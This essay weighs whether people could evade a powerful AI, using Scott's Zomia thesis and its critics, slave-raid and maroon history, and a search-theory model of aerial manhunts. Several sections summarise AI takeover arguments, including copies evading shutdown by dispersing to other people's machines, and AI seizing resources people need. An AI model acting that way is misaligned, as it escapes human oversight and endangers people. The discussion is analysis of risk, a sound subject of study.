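# Terrain, exit and evasion as defences against powerful AI

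## What would it mean to evade a powerful optimizing agent?

Evading a stronger party means staying out of its reach without defeating it, through distance, concealment or leaving. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the anthropologist James Scott (2009) argued that people in the highlands of Southeast Asia evaded lowland states for about two thousand years. Governments and companies now use AI to watch and sort people, and some researchers fear that AI systems will one day take control. Could people stay out of the reach of such systems, and what would they have to give up to do so?

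The experience of Karen villagers in Burma gives some idea of what people give up to evade a powerful agent. The army moved some villagers next to its bases, into what it called "peace villages", where it registered them, gave them identity cards, assessed their fields and took them as porters and labourers. Others fled upstream into what the army called "hiding villages", which Scott treats as an extreme case of evasion. A settlement of fifteen to twenty-five households would break into groups of seven or fewer, and into single families if soldiers kept coming. The families hid rice in small lots, opened many tiny plots and grew root crops that soldiers could not easily destroy or carry off. They gave up most of their schooling, trade, sport, village rituals and religious observance.

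A bookkeeper in a large city might want AI systems to know as little about her as possible. She pays in cash, leaves her phone at home and writes nothing online under her own name. Such advice is easy to find. Renn's *Become Illegible*, for example, urges readers to become less visible to governments and other bodies. But she has no hills to go to, and her bank, landlord and doctor all keep records that software can read. It is also less clear whom she is hiding from than in the villagers' case.

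Very little writing compares these two people, and none of it seems to be scholarly. Mollica (2026), in *Keeping the Cultural Uplands Alive*, relates Scott's highlands to AI, but the essay is about what happens to art and culture. Mollica also thinks the real uplands are mostly gone, and that the Americans who live most ungovernably today, such as the undocumented and the unhoused, did not choose their condition and suffer severely for it. Bednar (2025), in *Running for the (Digital) Hills*, takes the highlanders as a model for people online, with the state as the pursuer. The lack of comparisons may be partly because technologists mostly know Scott for an earlier book, *Seeing Like a State*, which looks at government from the top down. A speaker on Statecraft's *The James C. Scott Memorial Episode* recalls discovering Scott through online reviews of that book, and only later finding his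 work on how people resist.

### Terms

An *optimizing agent* is anything that pursues a goal by choosing the available actions that best advance it. Examples include a king who wants grain and sends collectors where the harvest is richest, a firm that sets prices to maximize profit, and an AI system that plans how to reach an objective. States and firms fit the definition only loosely, because their officials quarrel with one another and steal. An optimizing agent need not be conscious.

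*Legibility* is how easily an outside power can identify, count and record people and what they produce. Surnames, censuses and standard weights all increase it. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* summarizes James C. Scott's thesis as the claim that states can exert power only on what they can know about. That knowledge has always been crude. A tax roll, for example, leaves out nearly everything about a village. Scott wrote, "Certain forms of knowledge and control require a narrowing of vision" (quoted in AEI's *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*). Software that can read untidy records directly may need less of this simplification, so applying the concept to AI requires some care.

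*Friction of terrain* is Scott's term for how mountains, swamps and distance make people harder to reach and rule. Even on flat ground, a team of oxen eats the equivalent of its cartload of grain within 250 kilometres, so a court could not live on grain from much farther away.

*Dispersal* means living in many small, separate groups, so that no single action reaches everyone. Soldiers who find one Karen family still have to search for the others. Groups can be too small, because a lone household has nobody to help it through illness, a failed crop or a slave raid. Scott puts the minimum group size for long-run safety at several families.

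*Exit* means leaving a relationship or a territory, either to be free of it or to put pressure on whoever runs it. In 1600, Southeast Asia had about a sixth of India's population density, and families could move to empty land fairly easily. Scott compares this open frontier to an automatic brake on how much rulers could take from them.

### Who is pursuing

Hiding from AI may mean hiding from institutions that use it. Schneier and Penney (2026) warn that mass surveillance with AI will suffocate democratic societies. The historian Jill Lepore, in an interview with Scientific American, describes an "Artificial State" in which machines owned by corporations govern people who never consented to it. The pursuer in these accounts is still a human organization. It has budgets, laws, staff and rivals, and it wants taxes, labour, custom or obedience from the people it watches. People can therefore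 fight it in ways other than hiding. Schneier and Penney call for bans on facial recognition, limits on data collection and the break-up of powerful alliances between states and technology firms. Such organizations also have weaknesses. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) holds that technology imperils dictators as well as empowering them.

An AI system that has itself taken control is a different case. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He does not assume that these systems are cleverer than people. He supposes that the first AI able to do most human intellectual work arrives around 2036. Using an earlier estimate of computing costs, he calculates that the computers used to train it could run several hundred million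 copies for about a year each. That is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The figure depends heavily on the cost estimates, but his argument requires only that a very large number of copies act together.

The pursuer could also disperse and hide. Karnofsky argues that if people tried to switch off the servers, the copies could recruit human allies to rent property for them, split up among many sites, or run unnoticed on other people's machines. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had similarly argued in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on the website Self-Aware Systems, that an AI system has reason to spread copies of itself over a wide area, so that losing any one matters less.

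The difference matters because the pursuers need different things. The Burmese army wanted porters, so it had a reason to keep villagers alive. An AI in control might have no use for human labour, and no parliament or court would oversee it. The two cases can also overlap, since an AI that took over a government would inherit its cameras and databases.

### What the fugitive wants

Some people flee to stay alive. Others could survive where they are but flee so that nobody can give them orders. Still others leave, or threaten to leave, to get better terms from whoever governs them. A single strategy rarely serves all three goals.

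The Karen villagers who stayed beside the barracks could expect the Burmese army not to burn their houses, and in return they worked for it without pay. Those who hid escaped the forced labour but lived for days at a time on roots and leaves. Some walked to the refugee camps across the Thai border, where the army couldn't reach them but where they presumably had to live under somebody else's rules. None of them gained much say over how the army behaved.

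Leverage and concealment conflict, because a threat to leave works only if the ruler notices the departure and minds it, and hiding fails once the ruler notices. Bednar favours concealment because "the moment you become politically visible, everything changes". He does claim that each person who opts out makes everyone else harder to monitor, which is a kind of collective pressure, though nobody can use it to negotiate.

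Karnofsky's three forms of defeat, in which AI kills people, enslaves them or forcibly contains them, differ in similar ways. People who are killed lose everything, while enslaved people stay alive but under command. People whom an AI forcibly contains might live comfortably and receive few orders, but they could not bargain by threatening to leave. The bookkeeper's precautions may keep her out of a marketing database or a police file, but they would not protect her if an AI system attacked the food supply.

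### Why a goal-seeking agent gathers resources

An AI could become dangerous to people without being built to hunt them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

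Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measures an agent's power by the set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it can bring about from its position. A larger set means more power. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can treat its utility function (the numbers that rank outcomes for it) as drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If position A offers every lottery that position B offers and some more, the agent is then more likely to choose A, because it loses nothing by doing so and gains under some utility functions. If A extends B's set in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1. Death leaves an agent with a single lottery, so it will nearly always choose to survive. Money, energy and computing power tend to widen the set, whatever the agent wants.

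The prediction that agents will seek power has limited scope. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An agent content with most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants to be able to bring about the few good ones. The prediction is strongest for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since that is better than almost any alternative. It is weak in a world of many competing powers, where a bid for dominance is risky and takes a lot of resources.

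Power-seeking does not always come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept anyone else's choice of toppings, so that each has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, one of them can be sure of getting its outcome only if the others cannot block it. That agent therefore has a reason to weaken anyone who might.

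*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models what happens to a place that an agent does not care about, which is close to the hill villager's situation. The model divides the world into regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. The agent is indifferent to region *h* if nothing that happens there changes that sum. Let *u* be the most it can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from *h*. If the agent can take resources from *h*, recover at least what it spends on taking them, and use them to achieve more than *u* elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes them. This can hold even if the agent cares a little about *h*. If events in *h* can change its utility by at most Δ, every optimal plan still takes from *h* whenever the resources taken would let the agent achieve more than *u* + Δ elsewhere. In the model,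 the agent trades with the inhabitants only as long as it gains more from trade than from seizure.

The proof is short, and its result depends mostly on its assumptions. It assumes that the agent maximizes without error and knows effectively everything about its world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a real system with limited knowledge might never find the plan their theorem describes.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), objects to a different step. Thorstad argues that even if power would be useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise have several goals that limit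 one another. As evidence, he reports that the language model GPT-4o, told to imagine itself a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, refused to give everyone tumours for research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do when it could actually act. But the logical point is sound, and Tarsney does not claim that actual AI systems will have anything like random goals. The remaining claim is that an AI has reason to take the resources people need to live if it optimizes hard for a goal that doesn't include their welfare.

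### The case that evasion is hopeless, and the contrary intuition

Scott and the AI theorists both compare what an agent would gain by taking resources with what it would use up in taking them. In Scott's account, a lowland state hesitated to absorb a hill district when the grain and manpower it could expect were worth less than the administrators and soldiers it would have to send. Evasion in the hills kept the expected gain small and the effort required large. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI with no interest in what happens to people would leave resources alone only if taking them would use up more than they are worth.

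The strongest short argument that evasion is infeasible starts from the premise that an agent takes anything worth more to it than the resources needed to take it. Greater capability reduces the resources needed to search, travel and overcome resistance. Beyond some level of capability, even the small gain from reaching the most remote family exceeds the resources required, and people then survive only if the agent values them or has not yet got to them. The agent might also ruin the land they live on without ever looking for them. The argument does not require predicting how the agent would do any of this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare it to a game against a much stronger chess program, in which a person cannot foresee the program's moves but can be very confident that it will win.

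The opposing intuition is that people are too numerous and scattered for anything to reach them all. There are more than eight billion people, on every continent, and the last few thousand would be far harder to find than the first few billion. Even Karnofsky, who thinks AI could win, regards civilization as "pretty robust" because it came through two world wars without seeming close to collapse, though no side in those wars was trying to reach everyone.

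In another version of the intuition, the pursuer is divided. *The Creative Parasite*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that a superintelligence would split into competing factions and that people could persist in the gaps between them. This fits Tarsney's finding that the pursuit of power is harder to predict where no agent can hope for dominance. But gaps between powers are not always safe. Scott's highlanders lived on the edges of several states and had to guard against slave-raiders, among other dangers.

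## Does the historical evidence bear out Scott's account?

Scott claims that great numbers of people fled lowland states for the highlands between Vietnam and northeastern India, which he calls Zomia, and chose crops, settlements and customs that kept officials away. He also claims that rough ground and crops that are hard to seize make people harder to rule, whatever first brought them there. Historians of Southeast Asia have mostly attacked the first claim. Economists have tested parts of the second with African and global data, and it has held up better.

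### The case against a great flight to the hills

Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma, made the most detailed objections in *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010). He agreed that highland and lowland peoples grew apart in early modern times and that the highlanders shaped their own societies. But he searched Scott's notes for Burmese-language sources and found none. He also found that Scott had cited four of the more than ten thousand Burmese royal orders collected in a ten-volume edition. Scott thought royal records contained little hard information, but Lieberman replied that they include inventories, local inquests, contracts and legal rulings.

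Some of the resulting errors matter little, such as Scott's dating of an 1827 revolt to the late nineteenth century, but others affect his argument. Scott puts literacy in the region below 1 per cent, while Lieberman puts it at about 50 per cent in Burma around 1800, though lower for women. Scott says a court could draw grain and labour from no more than about 300 kilometres away, but Burma's last dynasty took large rice levies from the south of the country, 700 kilometres from its capitals. Scott does discuss water transport, but Lieberman complains that he never fits it into the 300-kilometre limit, even though distance protected people much less where boats could reach them.

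Lieberman's main objection is that few documents record people moving from the valleys to the hills. Some of Scott's examples are legends of flight from China, not from the Southeast Asian kingdoms. Others are accounts of people moving from one part of the hills to another, or of migrations that do not mention hills. The earliest specific movement into the Southeast Asian highlands that Lieberman could find in the book followed a failed revolt in 1807, and large migrations from southern China came only in the 1860s to 1890s. The hills also had inhabitants long before any refugees arrived, unlike the American swamps to which Scott compares them. Lieberman added some evidence of his own but still judged the combined evidence "a rather limited record of displacement and flight", except perhaps in central Vietnam.

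Lieberman also doubts that rulers wanted people as badly as Scott supposes. Scott argued that farming states, which had plenty of manpower, generally beat states that lived on tolls and sea trade. Lieberman thinks maritime commerce mattered as much as manpower to military success, and points to a long line of thinly populated trading powers, from Srivijaya to Melaka and then Aceh, Banten and Johor. If he is right, rulers with customs revenue had less reason to pursue villagers into the hills, and the hill peoples may have owed some of their freedom to rulers' lack of interest in them.

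The comparison with Borneo is the most serious objection to Scott's account, because it affects how one reads the rest of the evidence. Scott treats both the hills' many small languages and shifting cultivation, in which farmers clear a plot, use it for a few years and move on, as defences against the state. But according to *Zomia reconsidered*, a blog post that summarizes Lieberman's article, the highlanders of Borneo also shifted their plots and spoke many languages, with no predatory lowland state around them. Borneo did have coastal sultanates, including Brunei, and a defender of Scott could argue that their influence reached further inland than Lieberman allows. The interior of New Guinea, which Lieberman also discusses, is a clearer case, since foreign traders and slavers hardly touched it.

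So a people's way of farming is poor evidence that their ancestors fled from anyone. It may still have made them hard to tax, whether they moved their plots to avoid the tax collector or because the soil was exhausted.

### What the hill peoples wanted

Anthropologists have disputed the motives that Scott ascribes to highlanders such as the Hmong and the Mien. Hickman (2013), in *To Zomia or not to Zomia*, observes that Scott's story closely resembles one many Hmong migrants in the United States tell about themselves, in which "Hmong" means "free" and their history is a long search for independence. Hickman thinks the etymology is specious. The story also leaves out the Hmong who never left southwestern China, perhaps the majority, and those who fought on the communist side in the Indochina wars. Scott counts Hmong prophetic movements as a way of evading states, though most of them aimed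 to found one.

Hjorleifur Jonsson, who works with the Mien, once saw highlanders as non-state peoples himself, and says Scott took some of his lines from Jonsson's dissertation. In comments beneath Hickman's post, he explains that Mien refugees from Laos changed his mind. They had belonged to a militia that the CIA set up and paid for, and its leaders claimed to speak for the whole group. Such militias collected taxes and ran police and prisons. In Jonsson's view, talk of free highlanders and oppressive states comes only from times of hostility, and sometimes from commanders who need recruits. In calmer times, would-be chiefs competed for titles that only a lowland king could grant.

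The Marxist scholar Tom Brass attacked the book on different grounds in a 2012 review, calling it a "populist post-modern history of nowhere" in the title. He accused Scott of romanticizing small farmers and neglecting class. Jonsson's account of militia leaders gives that complaint some support, since villagers in the hills could escape a king's rule and still be under a militia leader's control.

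Mandy Sadan, a historian of the Kachin in northern Burma, accepts in her review of Scott's book that people did flee to the hills, but denies that flight defined the relation between hills and plains (Sadan 2010). Scott suggests that some hill peoples deliberately gave up writing, but she sees no evidence of this in Jinghpaw, the Kachin language she knows best. Many Jinghpaw chiefs could read, and used writing to deal with their neighbours. The British colonial army also recruited most eagerly from the groups living highest in the Kachin mountains, so altitude did not keep them out of an empire's service.

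Scott told The Chronicle Review, in *How real is Zomia?*, that he was delighted with the attention and had "a thick skin". He came closer to answering his critics in a July 2010 interview with Holtzman and Hughes, *Points of Resistance and Departure*, where he called non-state spaces "social creations and not merely geographical phenomena". On that view, a state in the mountains does not count against his account. He had also limited his claims to the period before about 1950. Other scholars defend the book more for the questions it raised than for its evidence. Tagliacozzo (2021), in *History, Zomia, Closure*, describes a receptive audience for Scott's work in Asian studies, and even *Zomia reconsidered*, which gives Lieberman's criticisms at length, treats the thesis as bold and in need of detailed local research.

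Some of that research has since appeared. In *Do mountains kill states?*, Leadbetter and Sastrawan (2024) credit Scott with restoring dignity to highland peoples but dispute the assumption that mountains are hostile to states. In the Kulen mountains of Cambodia, archaeologists using airborne lasers have mapped Mahendraparvata, a planned city with canals, temples and a huge reservoir. It covered 144 square kilometres and was probably an early capital of the Khmer empire, before Angkor grew up on the plain below. Leadbetter and Sastrawan chose their sites outside Scott's Zomia, so Kulen does not contradict his account of that region. But it shows that height alone will not keep out a state with a reason to settle there, which at Kulen may have been control of the rivers that watered the plain.

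### Do grain farmers get rulers?

Scott argued that states developed where people farmed grain because farmers have to store it, and tax collectors can seize it more easily than roots left in the ground. The usual theory among economists was that productive farming created a surplus that fed rulers. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, tested both explanations and concluded that cereals led to hierarchy and productive land did not.

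Their first test uses the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,267 mostly pre-industrial societies. It records political organization on five levels, from no authority above the village to a large state. The economists estimated how many more calories per hectare cereals could yield than roots and tubers in each place's climate. They used potential yields instead of the crops people actually grew because a state might make its subjects grow grain. Rulers cannot change the climate, so any link between the cereal advantage and hierarchy should run from crops to hierarchy. The method fails if climate affects hierarchy in some other way, for instance through disease.

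In a 2019 draft, Mayshar and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in the cereal advantage made a society about 20 percentage points more likely to have a cereal as its main crop. Growing cereals raised hierarchy by about 1.2 levels, roughly the step from a large chiefdom to a state. When they compared societies on the same continent and held land productivity constant, the estimate was about 1.1 levels, and productivity had no detectable effect.

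They looked for the same pattern in other periods. In AD 450, places with wild relatives of cereals but not of roots or tubers scored about 0.5 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 on which the average was 0.38. Places with wild relatives of both showed no such difference. This fits Scott's account well, since it suggests that farmers with an alternative to grain were less likely to end up with a state. The economists also followed countries through the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after 1492. Hierarchy rose where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals, but not where they only made the land more productive.

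Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reran the Ethnographic Atlas test for the Institute for Replication, using the original data and code, and got almost the same numbers. But the result weakened under several reasonable changes. Capping the highest 3 per cent of values for the cereal advantage halved the main estimate and left it statistically insignificant (p = 0.19). Controlling for broad climate zones as well as land productivity also made it insignificant. Among societies that farmed, those that relied more on farming had more hierarchy whether they grew grain or roots. The cereal theory keeps some independent support from the evidence on ancient states and the crop exchange, which Cook and colleagues did not re-examine, but the size of the effect in the Atlas is very uncertain.

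The finding supports Scott's view that some foods are easier to tax than others. But it concerns how rulers arose among the growers themselves, not how growers escaped a neighbouring state, and it does not show that anyone planted roots in order to escape. Mayshar and colleagues also concede that their main tests do not identify why grain matters. Stored grain might instead have required communal granaries and someone to run them, or encouraged trade that needed law and order.

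### Did rough land protect people from slave raiders?

Between 1400 and 1900, slave traders took more than 18 million people out of Africa, across the Atlantic, the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Other Africans captured most of them in raids or kidnappings. Nunn and Puga (2012) argue in *Ruggedness* that caves, cliffs and lookout points protected some of the people under attack, such as the Dogon of present-day Mali. They argue that the benefit still shows in national incomes because the slave trades did lasting damage where they were most severe.

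Their measure of ruggedness comes from a grid of elevations less than a kilometre apart. At each point they take the difference in height from each of the eight neighbouring points, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. They then average the results over a country, in hundreds of metres. Romania scores about 1.3, Italy 2.5 and Nepal 5.0. For 170 countries they estimate

log income per person = β₀ + β₁ · ruggedness + β₂ · (ruggedness × Africa) + β₃ · Africa,

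where "Africa" equals 1 for African countries and 0 for all others. The coefficient β₁ gives the effect of ruggedness outside Africa, and β₂ gives the additional effect inside it.

Outside Africa, the coefficient on ruggedness, β₁, is −0.203, so one more unit of ruggedness goes with about 18 per cent lower income. Steep land is hard to farm, build on and cross. The additional African effect, β₂, is +0.393. The two add up to +0.190, so in Africa one more unit of ruggedness goes with about 21 per cent higher income.

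The additional effect holds up under many checks, but the net gain is less certain. With controls for diamonds, soil, climate and distance from the coast, the gain within Africa falls to about 9 per cent. Excluding the ten smallest countries as well turns it into a loss of about 3 per cent, compared with a loss of 20 per cent elsewhere. The safer conclusion is that something in Africa offset most or all of the usual loss from rough land.

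Nunn and Puga have good reasons to think that this was protection from slavers. The effect is strongest in West Africa, where the slave trades took the most people, and absent in North Africa, where they took very few. No other continent shows a similar effect. More rugged countries also exported fewer slaves, and once Nunn and Puga account for slave exports, the difference in the effect between Africa and the rest of the world disappears.

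This study supports the friction of terrain more strongly than any other part of Scott's theory. It provides little evidence about dispersal, crops or customs, or about whether people moved to the hills or already lived there. The pursuers were raiders seeking captives, who had to reach a village only once, whereas a tax collector has to come back every year. A comparison between countries also can't show whether the hills reduced the total number of captives or led raiders to capture people in flatter places instead.

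### The maroons

Escaped slaves in the Americas, known as maroons, are in one respect better evidence than the hill peoples of Asia, because nobody doubts that they were fleeing slavery. In Jamaica, one group held the Cockpit Country, a maze of steep limestone hollows, and another held the Blue Mountains. In Suriname, maroons lived far up rivers broken by rapids. European troops found both kinds of country miserable to march and fight in.

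Terrain kept the maroons alive, but they got treaties because they also threatened the colonies. They raided plantations, carried off tools, weapons and people, and ambushed the expeditions sent after them. Planters abandoned exposed estates, and the colonies spent heavily on campaigns that failed to end the conflict. The free villages also encouraged other slaves to escape. By the 1730s in Jamaica, and by about 1760 in Suriname, colonial governments had come to think that peace would be cheaper than another campaign.

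In 1739 the Jamaican maroon leader Cudjoe made a treaty with the British that recognized his people's freedom and gave them 1,500 acres. In return, they had to send back later runaways, help the colony against slave rebels and foreign invaders, keep roads open to the neighbouring parishes, and let two white men live among them. Cudjoe could still punish his own people, but not with death. The British reached a similar settlement with the maroons of the Blue Mountains. The roads and the white residents took away part of the protection that the mountains had given.

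The Dutch in Suriname made peace with the Ndyuka in 1760, the Saramaka in 1762 and the Matawai in 1767. The maroons received their freedom and regular deliveries of goods, and they too promised to return new runaways. The Saramaka sheltered some anyway, but the treaties made escape harder for anyone still enslaved, because the people who knew the forest best now had a duty to hunt runaways. When slaves rebelled in Jamaica in 1760, maroons fought for the colony, and one of them shot the rebel leader Tacky. In Suriname in 1793, the Ndyuka killed Boni, who led a later maroon group to whom the Dutch had refused a lasting peace.

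The peace did not last for all who had signed it, either. Cudjoe's old town, Trelawny Town, went to war with the colony again in 1795. The British brought in tracking dogs from Cuba, and the maroons surrendered after a general promised that they could stay in Jamaica. The colony then deported more than five hundred of them to Nova Scotia.

Scott gives a similar example of refuge backed by weapons in his interview with Holtzman and Hughes. He says that desertion from the Confederate army during the American Civil War correlated closely with altitude. Men from the poor, high farms of Appalachia served in units of neighbours, so they could leave together, take their guns home and resist anyone who came to conscript them again. Appalachia remained a refuge, he says, until coal companies wanted its coal.

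### What evasion cost

Evasion usually made people poorer. The 18 per cent loss that Nunn and Puga find outside Africa is a rough guide to how much people lose by living on rugged land, though it describes whole countries today, not groups of fugitives in the past. A farmer who planted roots or tubers to avoid the tax collector might also have harvested less food. On about 99 per cent of the land that Mayshar and colleagues mapped, the best cereal could yield more calories per hectare than the best root or tuber, though these estimates leave out the labour that each crop needs.

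The evidence on health is thinner and mixed. Nunn and Puga cite research from Papua New Guinea that found people on steep land had poorer health and lower incomes, partly because they could not get cash crops to market. But Scott thought that people who spread out in the hills escaped many of the epidemics in crowded lowland towns.

Leaving a state also meant losing whatever protection it gave. Hill groups raided one another for slaves, and Lieberman notes that they sold some captives to the lowlands but kept a great many for themselves. The Chin of western Burma mostly fought lowland bandits and local strongmen, not the king. Lieberman also cites disputed research that finds exceptionally high rates of violence in societies without states.

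Mayshar and colleagues' draft includes a model in which farmers are better off under a selfish ruler than under no ruler. Without a ruler, people keep turning to banditry as long as it yields more than foraging. A ruler hires tax collectors only while each brings in more than his wage, so fewer people live off the farmers, and the ruler can also commit to a moderate tax. The model assumes that the ruler keeps bandits out and keeps his word about the tax. People had much better reason to leave where the ruler was the chief slave-raider.

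### Whose escape got into the record

The groups historians can study are mostly those that lasted. A band of runaways that soldiers caught within a month, or that starved in its first winter, may have left no trace. Most families who reached the hills and then drifted back to the valleys also left none. Counting only surviving communities makes evasion look safer than it was, an error known as survivorship bias. The maroons are an extreme case, because the best-known maroon groups were strong enough to make a government sign a treaty.

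The Ethnographic Atlas has the same problem. It describes about 94 per cent of its societies as they were in the nineteenth century or the first half of the twentieth, and Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that it over-represents isolated peoples with little hierarchy. If a neighbouring empire had conquered a people who grew root crops in 1500, the Atlas would probably include them as part of a larger society, if at all.

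People who hid well also left no records, which biases the evidence in the other direction. Scott told Holtzman and Hughes that "the job of peasants is to stay out of the archives". This is the best reply to Lieberman's complaint about missing documents, but it would excuse almost any lack of evidence. It is also weaker for Burma, where officials wrote detailed reports on people who moved without permission. If large numbers had gone into the hills, those officials would have had good reason to mention it.

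The pursuers' records help with both problems because they include the people who were caught. Nunn and Puga's figures for slave exports come from shipping records and from inventories that listed captives by ethnic group. Their comparison covers flat countries as well as rugged ones, which makes it better evidence than any collection of famous refuges. Still, Africa's hills did not stop the slave traders, who took 18 million people away during centuries when the continent's population was only 50 to 70 million.

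## Can terrain still hide people from a well-equipped searcher?

The slave raiders whom Nunn and Puga studied, and most of the armies in Scott's book, travelled on foot, on horseback or by boat. Scott warns in his preface that his analysis "largely ceases to be useful" for the period after 1945, because states by then had "distance-demolishing technologies". He lists railways, all-weather roads, the telegraph, the telephone, airpower, helicopters and information technology.

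His first chapter opens with complaints from people frustrated by rough country. A British gazetteer of Upper Burma from 1893 describes tracts where malaria killed the troops, carts could barely use the paths and the rains closed the whole area. Soldiers could march in but could not stay. According to a Chinese gazetteer, most of the peaks in southern Guizhou had no names, while a single river might have fifty names within fifty kilometres.

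Each technology on Scott's list removes some of these obstacles. A train or a lorry can supply a garrison far beyond the range of an ox-cart, and an all-weather road stays open through the monsoon. A district officer with a telegraph or telephone can report a revolt on the day it starts, before the rebels have moved on. Helicopters put soldiers on a ridge without a march through malarial forest, and aeroplanes can bomb a village that no road reaches. Aerial photographs show every peak, whether or not it has a name. Computers let police at a checkpoint look up a traveller registered at an office hundreds of kilometres away.

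To govern people, though, a state must do more than find and reach them. Officials must live in a village, or keep coming back, to tax it or conscript its young men. Aircraft make it much easier to find and attack people but help far less with governing them.

Governments dealt with that problem partly by filling the hills with other people, which Scott calls "engulfment". States moved valley farmers, who wanted land and whom officials presumed loyal, into the uplands. The states wanted timber and minerals from the hills and secure borders beyond them. They also made shifting cultivators settle in permanent villages and promoted cash-crop plantations, whose output officials could count and tax. Scott says that governments of every political kind have pursued this policy for at least a century, though "clumsily and with setbacks". Engulfment uses up the empty land into which people might have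 fled, so it works without the state having to find anyone.

### How long a complete search would take

Search theory began in the Second World War, when a US Navy research group studied how to find enemy submarines. One of its members, Bernard Koopman, wrote a report in 1946 with a formula for a searcher who moves about at random. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, gives it as

P = 1 − e^(−WL/A).

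Here P is the probability of finding the target, W is the width of the strip the searcher can see as it moves, L is the total distance it travels, and A is the area containing the target. To derive the formula, Koopman cut the searcher's path into *n* short pieces. Each piece covers a fraction WL/(*n*A) of the area, which is its chance of including the target. The chance that all the pieces miss is (1 − WL/(*n*A))^*n*, which approaches e^(−WL/A) as *n* grows.

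The quantity WL/A is the *coverage*. When it equals 1, the searcher has looked at as much ground as the area contains, but its path crosses itself, so it has seen some places more than once and others never. It has a 63 per cent chance of finding the target. If it misses, a second search with the same coverage again has a 63 per cent chance.

Suppose that 10,000 groups of people are hiding on the world's 149 million square kilometres of land, and that 100,000 aircraft are searching for them. Each aircraft flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip 250 metres wide, or 25 square kilometres an hour. In about 60 hours the fleet scans an area equal to all that land, which is one coverage, and finds about 6,300 of the groups. If *N* groups are hiding, an average of *N*e^(−c) remain undetected after *c* coverages. That average falls to 1 when *c* equals the natural logarithm of *N*. For 10,000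 groups, this takes 9.2 coverages, or 23 days.

Forest makes the aircraft's task harder. If trees cut the visible strip to 25 metres, every coverage takes ten times as long. Splitting into more groups helps much less:

| Groups in hiding | Width of strip seen | Coverages until one group is left | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 m | 9.2 | 23 days |
| 1,000,000 | 250 m | 13.8 | 34 days |
| 10,000 | 25 m | 9.2 | 230 days |
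| 1,000,000 | 25 m | 13.8 | 340 days |

Terrain multiplies the searcher's work, but dispersal increases it only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Splitting into a hundred times as many groups adds eleven days to the search of open ground, and would also make each group a hundred times smaller and less able to look after itself. Dispersal works better against a pursuer who has to send a patrol after every group it finds, because the work then grows in proportion to the number of groups.

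Even terrain that makes a search ten times harder gives little protection against a fleet that keeps growing. A constant fleet of 100 aircraft would take about 63 years to find all but one of the 10,000 groups on open ground and 630 years in forest. If the fleet started at 100 and doubled every year, the search would take five and a half years on open ground and less than nine in forest, so the forest would add just over three years.

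A fleet of this size is large but not absurd. Russia and Ukraine already deploy millions of drones (Arnold 2026, *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*). Most of those are small and cannot fly for long, though, and keeping 100,000 aircraft in the air at all times would require several times as many on the ground. Examining the photographs used to be the harder part. The fleet in the example photographs 2.5 million square kilometres an hour, the area Scott gives for all of Zomia. No staff of human analysts could keep up with that, but software can, which is probably the largest change AI makes to aerial search.

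### What the formula leaves out

Koopman assumed that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, but people need water and food, and they prefer places where they think nobody will see them. A searcher who knows this can leave out the ice caps and the open desert. Forests cover only about 40 million square kilometres, so if all 10,000 groups were in forest and the searcher knew it, the search would take two months instead of 230 days. If the searcher knew they were all in the forests of Zomia, it would take four days. A famous refuge therefore gives poor protection against this kind of searcher, because its fame reduces the area to be searched.

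Fugitives could try to exploit a searcher's wrong guesses, but that would only delay the searcher. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes a searcher's real chance of success from its own estimate of that chance. The paper proves that, for a target that stays in one place, the real chance under an optimal search plan approaches 1 as the search goes on.

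The second assumption is that the searcher's path is random, with each part of it independent of the others. Shubert objected that this cannot be literally true, because an aircraft cannot get from one place to another without flying through the places in between. He modelled the search as a continuous random drift along a line, and found that the average time to detection grew roughly with the square of the line's length. By that measure, Koopman's formula overstates how quickly a wandering searcher finds people. It understates how quickly a planned search does, because aircraft flying side by side in parallel strips would find every stationary group in a single coverage, which takes 60 hours in the example. If the groups keep moving, they can cross into strips already searched, and the random formula then becomes a fair approximation again.

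Koopman also assumed that the searcher sees everything within its strip and nothing outside it. Fugitives have the most hope of breaking this assumption. An airborne camera has a visible width of zero over people deep underground, so WL/A stays at zero however many aircraft fly past. Even a fleet that keeps doubling won't find them, at least until they have to come out or the searcher brings a different sensor. Thick forest can have a similar effect. If leaves hide a camp on the first flight, they will probably hide it on the tenth, so repeated passes with the same camera are less likely to find it than the formula predicts.

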